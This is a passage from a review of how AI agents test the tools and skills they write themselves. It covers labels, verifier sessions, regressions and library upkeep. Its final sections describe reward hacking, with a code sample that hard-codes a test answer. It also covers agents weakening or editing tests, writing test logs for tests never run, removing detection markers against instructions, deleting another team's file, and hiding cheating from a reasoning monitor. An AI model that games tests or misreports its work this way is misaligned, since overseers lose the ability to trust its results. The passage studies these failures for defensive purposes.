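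These figures compare saved tools with code that the agent writes afresh, so they don't isolate the labels' effect. The tool-making experiments come closer to isolating it. When GLM-4.7 worked from the written procedure alone, 75.7% of its tools gave the right verdict on every held-out case. Adding the three worked cases raised this to 84.9%, and the repairs then raised it to 94.5%.

One of the tools should return "true" when there are no violations, but the models kept adding a condition that required at least one. A test written by the same model would probably have contained the same mistake, which is why outside answers matter. When the model was given a worked case that marked the resulting verdict as wrong, it dropped the condition.

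Producing the labels took a lot of work, because experts had to spell out the logic of every decision point for the labelling program, which is close to writing the tools by hand. The team couldn't deploy the labelling program itself, because it reads complete historical records, while the tools have to query live systems with different formats and missing values. But a tool-maker may not need many labels. With Claude Opus 4.6 and five labelled cases per decision point, 91.8% of the tools passed, compared with 94.5% with the full set.

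A function can also match the labels for the wrong reason. This happened with the tool that became less faithful to the written procedure as it was repaired. Its first version correctly averaged over five minutes but used "later than" instead of "at or after", and failed six cases. A later version wrongly averaged over ten minutes but failed fewer cases.

Labels also describe past data, so a test can be correct for that data and still miss failures on live data. One tool passed its held-out cases but returned "true" suspiciously often in production, because the live data counted all events so far, while the procedure concerned events still in progress. Another data source switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75. A monitoring agent found both problems in the logs.

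### Live data from a running service

Many tools do little more than send a request to a company's software and return the answer. To test a tool that looks up a customer, an agent needs a real customer's ID, which it can't work out from the software's documentation. *ToolFactory* (2025) describes a system that turns such documentation into tools, and reports that 30% to 55% of the tools from one of its models failed because of improper input values.

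*ToolSmith* (Vakudavathu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the values from the service itself. The system first writes a test as an ordinary request with a placeholder, such as "show the orders of customer X". It then finds a function of the service that lists real customers and uses it to replace the placeholder with a real identifier. An agent in a sandbox receives the finished request and has to choose and call the new tool. This also tests whether the tool's description is clear enough for an agent to use, which a direct call to the function would not. The system checks that the output has the right format and fits the request.

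If the tool changes something, the system queries the service again afterwards. For a tool that updates a customer's address, the system would read the record back and check that it contains the new address. This catches a tool that reports success without having done anything.

Real data makes the inputs realistic, but a model still sets the expected result. If it confuses the billing address with the delivery address, the tool may change the wrong address and the check may read the wrong one too. Vakudavathu and colleagues report no measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens. A match between the tool's output and a known customer record would be stronger evidence than a model's assessment that the output fits.

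### A separate model as tester

An agent can also hand the testing to a second model, or to a new session of the same one. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for agent skills. One session writes a skill and uses it on a task. A separate verifier session receives the task, the input data and the output, but not the skill's code or the first session's reasoning. It writes tests for the output and explains any failures, and the first session then revises the skill.

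With Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles, the agent's pass rate on 85 tasks was 71.1% with these skills and 30.6% without any. Removing the verifier lowered the rate to 41.1%, though that result comes from a single run.

Whenever all of the verifier's tests passed, the system also ran the benchmark's hidden tests and told both sessions whether the skill had passed those too. It could do this up to five times per task, and the final score comes from the same tasks and hidden tests. An agent with a new problem has no hidden tests to consult, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how the system performs without them.

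The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how often the verifier was right when it approved a skill. The 85 tasks took an average of 2.4 rounds of hidden tests, or about 204 rounds in total, and 75 tasks ended with a full pass. The hidden tests therefore confirmed only about 37% of the verifier's approvals. Approval by a separate session was often wrong, even though difficult tasks account for many of the failed rounds and some hidden tests required details the verifier couldn't have known.

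One task, finding a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness, shows both kinds of error. The verifier calculated the period itself and accepted any answer within 1% of its own, so it passed an answer that was too imprecise for the hidden tests, which checked five decimal places. Later it compared more strictly and rejected 3.24156 days because its own method gave 3.24158, although the rejected answer was more accurate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the verifier can't distinguish its own error from the agent's.

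Choosing a different or stronger model doesn't reliably solve this. Haeri and Ghelichi had six models test the same 30 faulty drafts, which Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had written. Without the specification, Sonnet caught every fault, including those in its own drafts, while the larger Opus 4.8 caught half. GPT-5.5 caught 93% but rejected 56% of the correct drafts. With the specification, all six caught at least 93%, and GPT-5.5 no longer rejected any correct drafts. The two smallest models still rejected about half or more of the correct drafts, so a tester has to be capable enough to apply the specification's rules.

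### When there is no specification

An agent that invents a tool mid-task usually has only the user's request, so most of the evidence above may seem irrelevant to it.

The agent could try to write the specification itself. Haeri and Ghelichi gave Sonnet 4.6 only the tickets and had it write rules, then tests based on those rules. The tests raised no false alarms but caught only 47% of the faults, because the rules mostly restated the ticket. For `clamp`, a function that restricts a number to a range, the model wrote a harmless rule for when the two limits are equal but none for when the lower limit is above the upper one, the case that the drafts got wrong.

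When the model was prompted for error and boundary conditions first, its tests caught every fault but also rejected 33% of the correct drafts. One of its rules, for example, required Roman numerals to be in capitals. In the same experiment, a tester that wrote no rules and was told only to test invalid and boundary inputs caught every fault and rejected no correct drafts. So an agent gains little by writing its own specification first, and a poor specification can narrow its tests.

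Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 tools are faulty. Tests from the first set of rules would pass 212 faulty tools along with the 600 correct ones, so 26% of the tools that pass would be faulty. Tests from the second set would reject all 400 faulty tools but also about 200 correct ones, and an agent that trusts those tests would try to fix code that already works.

Part of the specification may already be written down. Qi and colleagues examined 200 incomplete tests, and for 120 of them the missing information was in files the agent could have read. Telling the agent to use the project's own test data and helper functions raised the share of complete tests by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. For a common function such as the median, the agent can look up the definition in published documentation.

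Kujanpää and colleagues also tested how well an agent performs without labels. For each decision point, their system investigated three unlabelled cases, wrote ten candidate tools and used the candidates' majority answer on each case as the expected value. A model also reviewed the code against the written procedure. This produced fully correct tools 91.6% of the time, less than three points below the version with labels. With one candidate instead of ten, the rate was 8.6 points lower.

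That is an impressive result for agreement, but the system also had a detailed written procedure and access to live data. When the team clarified the ambiguous parts of the procedure, Opus 4.7 reached 99.1% without any labels. The clearer text seems to have helped more than thousands of labelled cases.

Some expected answers depend on a decision that a person has to make. If the lower limit in `clamp` is above the upper one, the function could raise an error, swap the limits or return one of them, and each would suit some users. A model can flag the case, but until someone chooses, using a more careful model or a longer test suite won't show which behavior is correct.

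Asking the user is often the easiest way to get expected answers. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, the model wrote rules for the eight main functions, and a person would have had to add or correct only five rules in total. For the median tool, the agent could ask what to return for an even number of values and what to do with an empty list. The user can answer both questions in a few seconds, which gives the agent two expected results that it did not make up.

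## What happens when a faulty tool is saved and reused

Suppose the agent saves its faulty median function without asking anyone about lists of even length. Some weeks later, a task calls for an example of an order with a typical delivery time, so the agent builds a second tool on the first:

```python
def typical_order(orders):
    """Return an order with the median delivery time."""
    middle = median([o["days"] for o in orders])
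    return next(o for o in orders if o["days"] == middle)
```

For orders that took 2, 3, 9 and 14 days, the faulty `median` returns 9, and `typical_order` returns the order that took nine days. The lookup always succeeds because the faulty `median` always returns a number from the list. When someone corrects `median`, it returns 6, and `typical_order` crashes because no order took six days. This is a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. No test of `median` alone would reveal it, since `median` is now correct.

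Agents do use saved material on tasks other than the one that prompted it. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) followed an agent that learned to operate the image editor GIMP and built up 27 skills over 35 rounds of practice. In 43.3% of its skill calls, the agent fetched a skill that it had written for a different task. (The logs don't show whether it then followed the skill.)

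Parts that work alone can also fail when combined. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports this problem in skills that researchers trained into a model, rather than in code. Of 72 trained skills, 70 would have passed a test on their own, yet every pair interfered when the model had to apply both in one call.

### Eleven related tasks and 222 saved tools

*EvolveTool-Bench* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) uses sessions of 11 tasks to study how a tool library behaves over time. The later tasks in each session draw on the same abilities as the earlier ones.

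| Kind of task | Number per session | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Use the tools supplied at the start |
| Gap | 2 | Do something that no existing tool can do |
| Variant | 2 | Do something similar, by reusing a tool or writing another |
| Compose | 1 | Combine several tools |
| Regress | 1 | Repeat an earlier ability now that the library has grown |
| Adversarial | 2 | Cope with unusual or malformed input |

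Many of the tasks involve file formats that exist only in the benchmark, so the model can't rely on code it saw in training. Each session starts with a fresh library.

In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through eight sessions three times with each method of making tools. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy counted only the 51 tasks whose answers a program could check, and the agents passed about a third of them. (The paper's April version gives 63% to 68%, but it covers all 99 tasks, including some without such a check, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

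They also ran the experiment again, kept the source code of every tool, and replayed each tool on inputs the agent had never seen. There were 10 to 22 of these per tool, roughly half of them ordinary and half unusual. The results were very poor:

| Method | Saved tools | Tools with any right answer | Unusual inputs handled without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot (writes code and doesn't test it) | 119 | 0 | 51.8% |
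| ToolMaker-style (diagnoses and rewrites) | 19 | 0 | 52.6% |
| CREATOR-style (decides, then writes) | 84 | 7 | 53.6% |
| All | 222 | 7 | 52.5% |

Of the 222 tools, 215 (97%) got every held-out input wrong. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call this "silent rot" because the tools run cleanly and nothing in the session flags them. The name is a little misleading, since the tools were wrong from the start and, by the paper's own measure, crashed on nearly half of the unusual inputs.

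### How the sessions could still pass

An agent with a library of broken tools could still pass a third of its tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute this to the difference between the inputs in the tasks and the held-out inputs. A session's checker scores the answer to a task, which usually depends on one call with one input, and the agent has just written the tool to fit that input. The held-out inputs cover everything the tool is supposed to handle. An agent using the faulty `median` would likewise do well as long as it always had an odd number of orders.

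This is probably part of the explanation, but the agents may also have passed tasks without help from their tools. None of the tool-making methods completed detectably more tasks than an agent that had only the seed tools. One-Shot had the highest completion rate in the main experiment, yet none of its 119 tools gave a right answer in the replay. About two-thirds of the calls to existing tools came in tasks that failed. That rate was similar for the agent with only seed tools, so the failures may have been due more to hard tasks and a small model than to bad tools.

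A third possibility is that a tool's output was useful to the model but not in the form the held-out tests required, which can also happen in *Tool-Genesis*.

### One decoder in detail

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy trace one tool, `decode_abr_format`, through a session they ran with a larger model, Claude Sonnet. ABR is one of the benchmark's own formats for storing records as raw bytes. The first gap task requires reading ABR data, so the agent wrote a decoder and a file of tests for it. The decoder scored 0.50 on those tests, which presumably means half of them passed.

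Four later tasks need the same ability: a variant, the compose task, the regress task and an adversarial one. The agent reused the decoder twice, once correctly and once incorrectly. The session's completion rate was 95%, but when the researchers replayed the decoder on six ordinary and six unusual inputs, it got none of the ordinary ones right and ran without crashing on half of the unusual ones.

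The decoder scored 0.50 on the agent's own tests, which isn't a pass by any normal standard, and a rule that every test must pass would have kept it out of the library. The paper presents it as a tool that validated itself and then failed hidden tests. The agent's tests did overrate the decoder, which scored zero on the hidden tests, but they also showed that it had a problem.

The decoder also can't account for most of the session's success, because the agent reused it only twice. The 95% can't be a simple share of 11 tasks, since ten out of 11 is 91% and all 11 would be 100%. It may be an average over several runs (the Sonnet experiment repeated each session four times, so 42 out of 44 would fit), or it may include partial credit. The example still shows that a nearly perfect session can leave the library with a decoder that fails every ordinary decoding test.

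### Were the tools wrong, or just in the wrong format?

The held-out tests behind the 97% were possible to pass. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy checked this by writing their own reference tools, which passed all 16 test suites. They found two faulty test cases in the process, but correcting them changed no tool's score. One tool written by Haiku, which checks records against a schema, also got everything right in all three runs.

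The reference tools show that someone who knows the required output can pass the tests, but not that the agent knew it. If a test suite expects a list of records with particular field names that the task never mentioned, a decoder could read every byte correctly and still score zero.

The scores make this explanation more plausible. Most bugs affect only some inputs. The faulty `median` would get about half of a random set of lists right, and a tool that was right on 30% of ordinary inputs would fail on six in a row only 12% of the time. Since 215 of the 222 tools scored exactly zero, the usual fault must be one that makes every output fail. Misreading the file format would have this effect, but so would returning correct data under the wrong names.

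Some tools were also tested on the wrong thing. One of Sonnet's tools in the paper's gallery, `compute_crc32`, calculates a checksum, a number used to detect accidental changes in data. It never crashed and always returned a valid type of output, but it scored zero for correctness. The function may still calculate checksums correctly, because the suite tested the whole ability for which the agent had written the tool, and the checksum was only one step of that. The input format may also have been wrong. Another tool from the same session takes its data as text, and if the suite gave `compute_crc32` text too, the function would have returned −1 every time, because it accepts only raw bytes.

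It is unclear how many of the 222 tools were helpers like this. One-Shot saved about five tools per session, but the 16 suites average only two abilities per session, so many of its tools must have been helpers or duplicates.

The sample is also weighted towards tools that were likely to be unreliable. More than half came from a method that doesn't test its code. The other two methods adapt CREATOR and ToolMaker to tasks that lack the reference tests or code repositories they were designed to use. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model. The 97% therefore doesn't estimate how often tools that pass decent tests are wrong. A better experiment would state the output format in each task, score helper functions on whether they do what they were written to do, and repeat the replay with a strong model.

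Even a format error can cause a failure when one tool in a library uses another's output. A model can read an unexpected field name and carry on, but a tool that looks up `record["id"]` will crash if the record it receives names that field `identifier` instead.

### Whether self-written skills help at all

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no skills, agents with skills prepared by people, and agents with skills they wrote themselves. These are Agent Skills, a broader category than Python tools. The benchmark has 87 tasks, including flood forecasting and spreadsheet work, and a program checks every answer. When agents wrote their own skills, one session studied the task and wrote the skills without solving it, and a new session then tried to solve the task with them. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

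| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Prepared skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Prepared skills helped a lot, and self-written ones came out 8 to 12 points *below* having none. (An earlier version of the benchmark found a drop of only 1.3 points, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, still cites.)

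Li and colleagues read 12 runs with especially large gaps to find out why. One task asks for the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The self-written skill included a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres and a script that converted them. The solving session ran the script without checking it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, though every other step was correct. The prepared skill contained the opposite warning. Ten days later, however, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the error was partly due to an unclear specification.

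In another task, the writing session produced a correct answer while exploring, but the run ended before the solving session could produce one. The clearest success wasn't really reuse either, because the writing session had put the answer in the skill by listing the exact components to fix in that one web page.

I am cautious about the size of the drop, because the audit explains only part of it. With Codex and Gemini, 10 of the 12 runs examined never opened the self-written skills. An unopened skill should not change the score, yet these two agents had the largest drops. Missing runs could account for at most one point of the drop with Codex and three with Gemini. Some other difference between the runs may explain the rest, or the few skills that the agents did open may have lowered the scores a great deal.

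Agents in the experiment also wrote each skill for one task and used it on that task without testing it first, so the experiment didn't test most of the reasons for keeping a library. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found similarly weak results for self-written skills in investment management. It suggests that such skills might still help if agents kept, tested and corrected them over many tasks, but didn't try this. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of agents that revise their skills over time, found that the effect depends strongly on the model. Small collections of well-revised skills worked best, while a wrong skill saved early could lower performance on later tasks for a long time.

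### Merging tools that overlap

A library that only grows also becomes harder to search. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents did substantially worse when they had to pick out the useful skills themselves from those available. The largest collection tested held 34,000 skills.

*ToolLibGen* (2025) deals with this by merging tools. Its pipeline first wrote separate Python tools for each question in a large solved set, which produced 175,000 tools for mathematics alone. Many overlapped, and some shared a name but did different things, such as two versions of `get_root` for different kinds of equation. A model then sorted the tools into narrow topics. For each topic, a coding agent designed a few general tools to replace the specific ones, and a reviewing agent had GPT-4.1 solve the original questions with the new tools. If something was missing, the coding agent revised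 the tools, up to three times. This process reduced the mathematics tools to 8,900.

The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly. "Old" questions come from the same sets as the tools, and "new" ones come from a different dataset.

| Tools | Science, old | Maths, old | Medicine, old | Science, new | Maths, new | Medicine, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 49.3 | 66.7 | 48.6 | 67.0 | 55.8 |
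| Separate | 64.7 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 48.8 | 68.2 | 54.6 |
| Merged | 75.9 | 59.3 | 75.6 | 51.3 | 71.4 | 59.1 |

On new questions, the separate tools made almost no difference, and the merged ones added about three or four points. The main reason seems to be that the merged tools were easier to find. As the number of source questions rose from 1,000 to 20,000, the agent found the right separate tool less often, but its success at finding the right tool in the merged library stayed high.

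The paper describes the merging as "without loss of functionality", but its review step can't establish this. GPT-4.1 can solve many of the original questions without a tool, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the merged tool works. The tools also enter the library after the last round of revision, even if the reviewer isn't satisfied.

Merging shrank the mathematics library by a factor of about 20, so a fault in one merged tool can affect requests that 20 separate tools used to handle. If an agent merged `median` with `median_high`, it could easily keep the wrong rule for both. Before merging, though, an agent can use the overlap to test tools meant to do the same thing against each other. If a library holds both a correct and a faulty `median`, running them on random lists will soon produce different results. The agent still needs a definition of the median to decide which is right.

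### Changing a tool without breaking others

Most work on agent skills is about building libraries, and *SkillLens* (2026) points out that debugging and maintenance have had too little attention. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), for example, Voyager never removes a skill, and neither does ASPIRE, a more recent robot system that checks each skill only once, when it enters the library.

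The simplest safeguard is versioning. The system described in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) saves every accepted change to a skill as a new numbered version, keeps the old versions on disk, and records each decision. If a change goes wrong, a developer can see which version the agent was running and restore an earlier one. But the system loads only the newest version of each skill. If `median` worked this way, `typical_order` would switch to the corrected function at once and crash. Ordinary software often avoids this by letting each program specify which version it needs. `typical_order` could then stay on version 1 until someone adapted it, but it would keep using the wrong median in the meantime.

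A regression test catches this kind of break before the new version goes live. After a change to `median`, the agent should rerun the tests for `median` and for every tool that calls it. If someone had written a test that ran `typical_order` on four orders, it would have failed.

A saved test can also enforce a fault. If the agent copied the expected value from faulty code, the test will fail when the code is corrected, so it helps to record where each expected value came from. When a new version of the code fails a test, the agent should trust the expected value over the code if the value came from the user or published documentation. If the agent copied the value from an older version, the failure shows only that the behaviour has changed.

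Some systems rerun whole tasks instead. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes one called PSN, which undoes a reorganisation of its skills if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%, so one extra failure is enough to trigger this. Three tasks are as weak a basis for judging a change as for judging a new tool, so many bad changes will be kept. Harmless changes will often be undone too. If an agent normally solves 80% of its tasks, it will fail at least one of the three 49% of the time even when the change is harmless.

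*Selm* (2026) accepts a change only if the whole library does better on a fixed set of validation tasks. This prevents many bad edits, though the average score can rise even when a change breaks a rarely used tool.

Without such checks, an agent can keep repairing a tool without making it more reliable. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a skill for formatting answers that an agent kept changing in response to the latest failure. One edit added an instruction to keep units, as in "10 mg". The next added an instruction to drop units that the question had already stated, and a later one changed the rule again for currencies. Other edits overwrote instructions that had worked. In the GIMP experiment, the agent repeatedly revised its skills for adding a transparency layer, and the system accepted the edits, but the task succeeded in only two of 35 rounds.

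### Retiring tools and counting how they are used

An agent can also remove saved tools, but *Beyond Gain* (2026) shows that a tool's failure to improve results isn't enough reason to remove it. If an agent solves 90% of a certain kind of task with or without a tool, the tool adds nothing and can be removed. If the agent solves only 10% either way, the gain is also zero, but the agent still fails at most of the tasks and needs a better tool. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check how well the agent does without the tool, and repeat the check when the underlying model changes.

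After a faulty tool is retired, the agent may also need the same function again and write it with the same fault. Selm guards against this by keeping a list of retired names that new tools may not use. An agent could accidentally get around the list by giving the next version a different name, such as `middle_value`, so it would be better to keep the input that exposed the fault and test any similar tool on it.

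Some of this upkeep needs almost no calls to a model. *SkillOps* (2026) uses fixed rules to find identical code, missing checks, mismatched types and frequent failures. This helped agents that rely heavily on searching their library, but for some other agents it made no difference or interfered with their own repairs. Rules like these would find two identical copies of the faulty `median` without detecting the fault.

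A tool that an agent calls often can look valuable even when it is defective, so Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recommend counting correct and incorrect reuse separately. Suppose an agent called `median` 40 times last month, 30 of them in tasks that succeeded, and 60 times this month, 33 of them in tasks that succeeded. Use has risen by half, but the share of calls made in successful tasks has fallen from 75% to 55%. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call this pattern, in which an agent relies more and more on a defective tool, a "reuse trap".

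The split count can also mislead, because a task can fail for reasons unrelated to the tool or succeed despite a wrong result from it. In their experiment, most calls to the supplied seed tools also came in failed tasks. A falling success rate is therefore a reason to examine a tool, not proof that it is faulty. The next step is to compare the outputs of some of its recorded calls with answers from another source, which requires a log of each call's inputs and output. If the tools are versioned, like those that Kujanpää and colleagues describe, the log can also record which version produced each output.

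## When a model games its own tests

Suppose an agent's test of [1, 2, 3, 4] expects 2.5, and the faulty median function fails it. The agent could rewrite the function so that it averages the two middle values. It could also do this:

```python
def median(values):
    if values == [1, 2, 3, 4]:
        return 2.5
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The two new lines only make the test pass. The function still returns 4 for [2, 3, 4, 5], where the right answer is 3.5.

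The original fault was an honest mistake, because the code was meant to find the median of any list but got some of them wrong. The new version games the test by making it pass without fixing the fault. Researchers call this reward hacking, or simply cheating. You can apply the label without knowing what the model intends, by checking whether the change follows from the specification. A special case for [1, 2, 3, 4] doesn't follow from it, but one that raises an error for an empty list does, because the Python documentation's definition calls for that error.

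### Ways to pass without doing the work

Hard-coding an expected answer, as above, is easy to spot in a function of five lines. (A tool that fits only the one input its author had in mind can fail in a similar way, but its code at least attempts the general task.)

An agent can also leave the function unchanged and delete the test or weaken it, for example by changing `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` to `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) > 0`. This form of gaming is harder to judge because some edits to tests are legitimate. Correcting a wrong expected value from 2 to 2.5 looks much like changing 2.5 to 3 so that a faulty function passes. A reviewer can tell which edit is right only by checking the specification.

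Another form hides errors behind a plausible return value:

```python
def typical_delivery(order_ids):
    try:
        return median([fetch_order(i)["days"] for i in order_ids])
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

Suppose an agent writes a function that returns zero days if the order database is offline. A test that only checks for a number will pass, even though the function has fetched nothing. Human programmers write code like this too, often with good intentions, so it is hard to tell from the code alone whether the agent was gaming the test or used bad judgement.

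Finally, an agent can report results for tests it never ran. A language model can write "All 12 tests passed" whether or not any test exists.

### Why training can produce it

Developers train models to write code partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score often comes from tests. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls passing unit tests a proxy for working code, and a model can learn to pass the tests without writing code that works. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers have begun to run into this problem as they rely more on reinforcement learning for software tasks.

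A little algebra shows when training favours gaming. Say a model games a share *q* of its attempts, gamed attempts pass with probability *g*, and honest ones pass with probability *h*. If every pass earns one point, the average reward is

*q* × *g* + (1 − *q*) × *h*

A small increase in *q* changes this average in proportion to *g* − *h*, so more gaming earns more reward whenever gaming passes more often than honest work. The incentive is strongest on hard tasks, where *h* is small. However, training can only reinforce gaming that the model already tries occasionally.

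Catching some of the cheating doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to cheat. If a monitor catches a share *m* of the gamed passes and gives them zero points, gaming still scores higher on average as long as *g* × (1 − *m*) is greater than *h*, where *g* and *h* are the pass rates of gamed and honest attempts. With *g* = 1 and *m* = 0.6, gaming scores higher on every task that honest attempts pass less than 40% of the time. Heavier penalties can backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used a monitor of the agents' written reasoning as part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

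The habit may also spread beyond coding. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) summarises a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that discovered how to game coding tasks during training went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks.

An agent that makes its own tools has many opportunities to game its tests. On an ordinary software project, other people have usually written at least some of the tests, and a separate system runs them. An agent making its own tool may write the function, write the test, run it and report the result. When a test fails, the agent can change the function, the test, the way the test is run or the report. Only fixing the function or correcting a faulty test makes the tool more trustworthy.

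### Tests that no honest program can pass

Cheating is hard to measure because a gamed pass and an honest pass look the same in the results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by making honest passes impossible. It takes coding problems from two existing benchmarks and uses a model to alter the tests so that they contradict the task description. One version has a single wrong expected value, and the other has two tests that expect different answers for the same input. The agent's instructions were to follow the description, to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore broke the instructions, so the pass rate was the cheating rate.

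Of the tasks, 349 came from SWE-bench and involved large projects with many files, and 103 were short problems from LiveCodeBench. On the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models cheated much less on the short problems (only 2.9% for GPT-5 with one wrong value), but they had no tools for editing files there.

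Cheating methods differed by developer. When the tests contradicted each other, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for over 79% of their cheating. GPT-5 and o3 also hard-coded answers, wrote functions that counted their own calls so they could return a different result for the same input the second time, and returned objects programmed to equal whatever the test compared them with. These last three methods got past the rule against modifying tests.

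These models are old, so their cheating rates are weak evidence about current ones. The rates also measure how often a model cheats when it can't pass honestly, not the share of ordinary passes that are fake. Most tests in a well-kept project can be passed honestly. But an agent that writes its own tests often gets an expected value wrong, and so accidentally creates a test it can't pass honestly.

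Zhong and colleagues also tested what reduces cheating:

- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.
- Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the edits. It helped most with models like Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing, and left hard-coding possible.
- Letting the agent stop and flag the task for a human lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 changed much less.
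- Stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate on the short problems with contradictory tests from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

Allowing several submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised the average pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Most tool-making systems include a repair loop of this kind.

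### Results for tests that never ran

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to tool-making, because its agents rewrote their own code and tools. The system started with one coding agent that had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, and that agent read the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposed a new feature and built it into its own code. The system then scored the new agent on a coding benchmark and kept it if it still worked and could still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, partly because the agents had written better editing tools.

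*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of its own project, describes cases in which an agent wrote a log of unit tests it hadn't run, showing that they had all passed. The log became part of the text that the model read at its next step, so the agent went on as though its changes had passed.

It isn't clear that this was gaming in the full sense. A language model that has seen thousands of test logs can write another one without running a test, because a log usually comes next at that point in the text. Either way, an untested tool enters the library with a record of success.

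In a follow-up experiment, the researchers wrote a scoring function that used special markers in the agent's output to detect made-up tool use, and had the system improve its score. In many runs, the agents found changes that actually addressed the problem. In others, an agent removed the markers despite explicit instructions not to, and one such version got a perfect score. The researchers noticed because the system keeps a history of every change.

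The two cases differ in what the agent could change. Agents could not edit the benchmark or the process that selected agents, so a fake log could mislead an agent about its own work but should not have raised its benchmark score. Agents could remove the markers, and the detector failed once the markers were gone.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

The best current comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with those in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

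| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with open weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes more than gaming tests. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. The tracker doesn't cover tool-making, where a model's cheating rate could be higher or lower.

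Small differences in the table also mean little. With 25 scenarios, always cheating in one of them raises a model's average by four percentage points. The 4.1% for Opus 5.5 could therefore come almost entirely from one scenario or from occasional cheating in many, and its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 4% and 60% is far too large to explain this way, so the choice of model matters.

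Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. That pattern no longer seems to hold, since the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat least. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, but according to the news site CyberScoop, the researchers found no link between cheating and capability and suspect that training methods are the cause. The models also failed to acknowledge their cheating, and less than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. Asking an agent whether it tested its tool properly is therefore a poor check.

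The most direct figures on how much a pass proves come from cybersecurity. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so 37% of the passes involved cheating and were not evidence of skill. The strictest warning cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when warned. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure. A tool-making agent can't look up the answer to a new problem online, so the 37% figure shouldn't be applied to saved tools.

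### How one accepted cheat leads to others

A saved tool is also an example for the next agent that reads it. Vaid's 17 experiments, published in November 2026, tested how such examples affect other agents. Each agent got a problem from *ImpossibleBench* whose tests included one wrong expected value. The rules forbade special-casing or editing tests, but the agent could abort with an explanation. Most experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

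7% of these agents cheated when working alone. In a further comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included one added sentence, stating that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. This finding may matter more for tool-making than the ones about teams, because many tool-making systems use the same rule, and an agent whose prompt states it is in a similar position.

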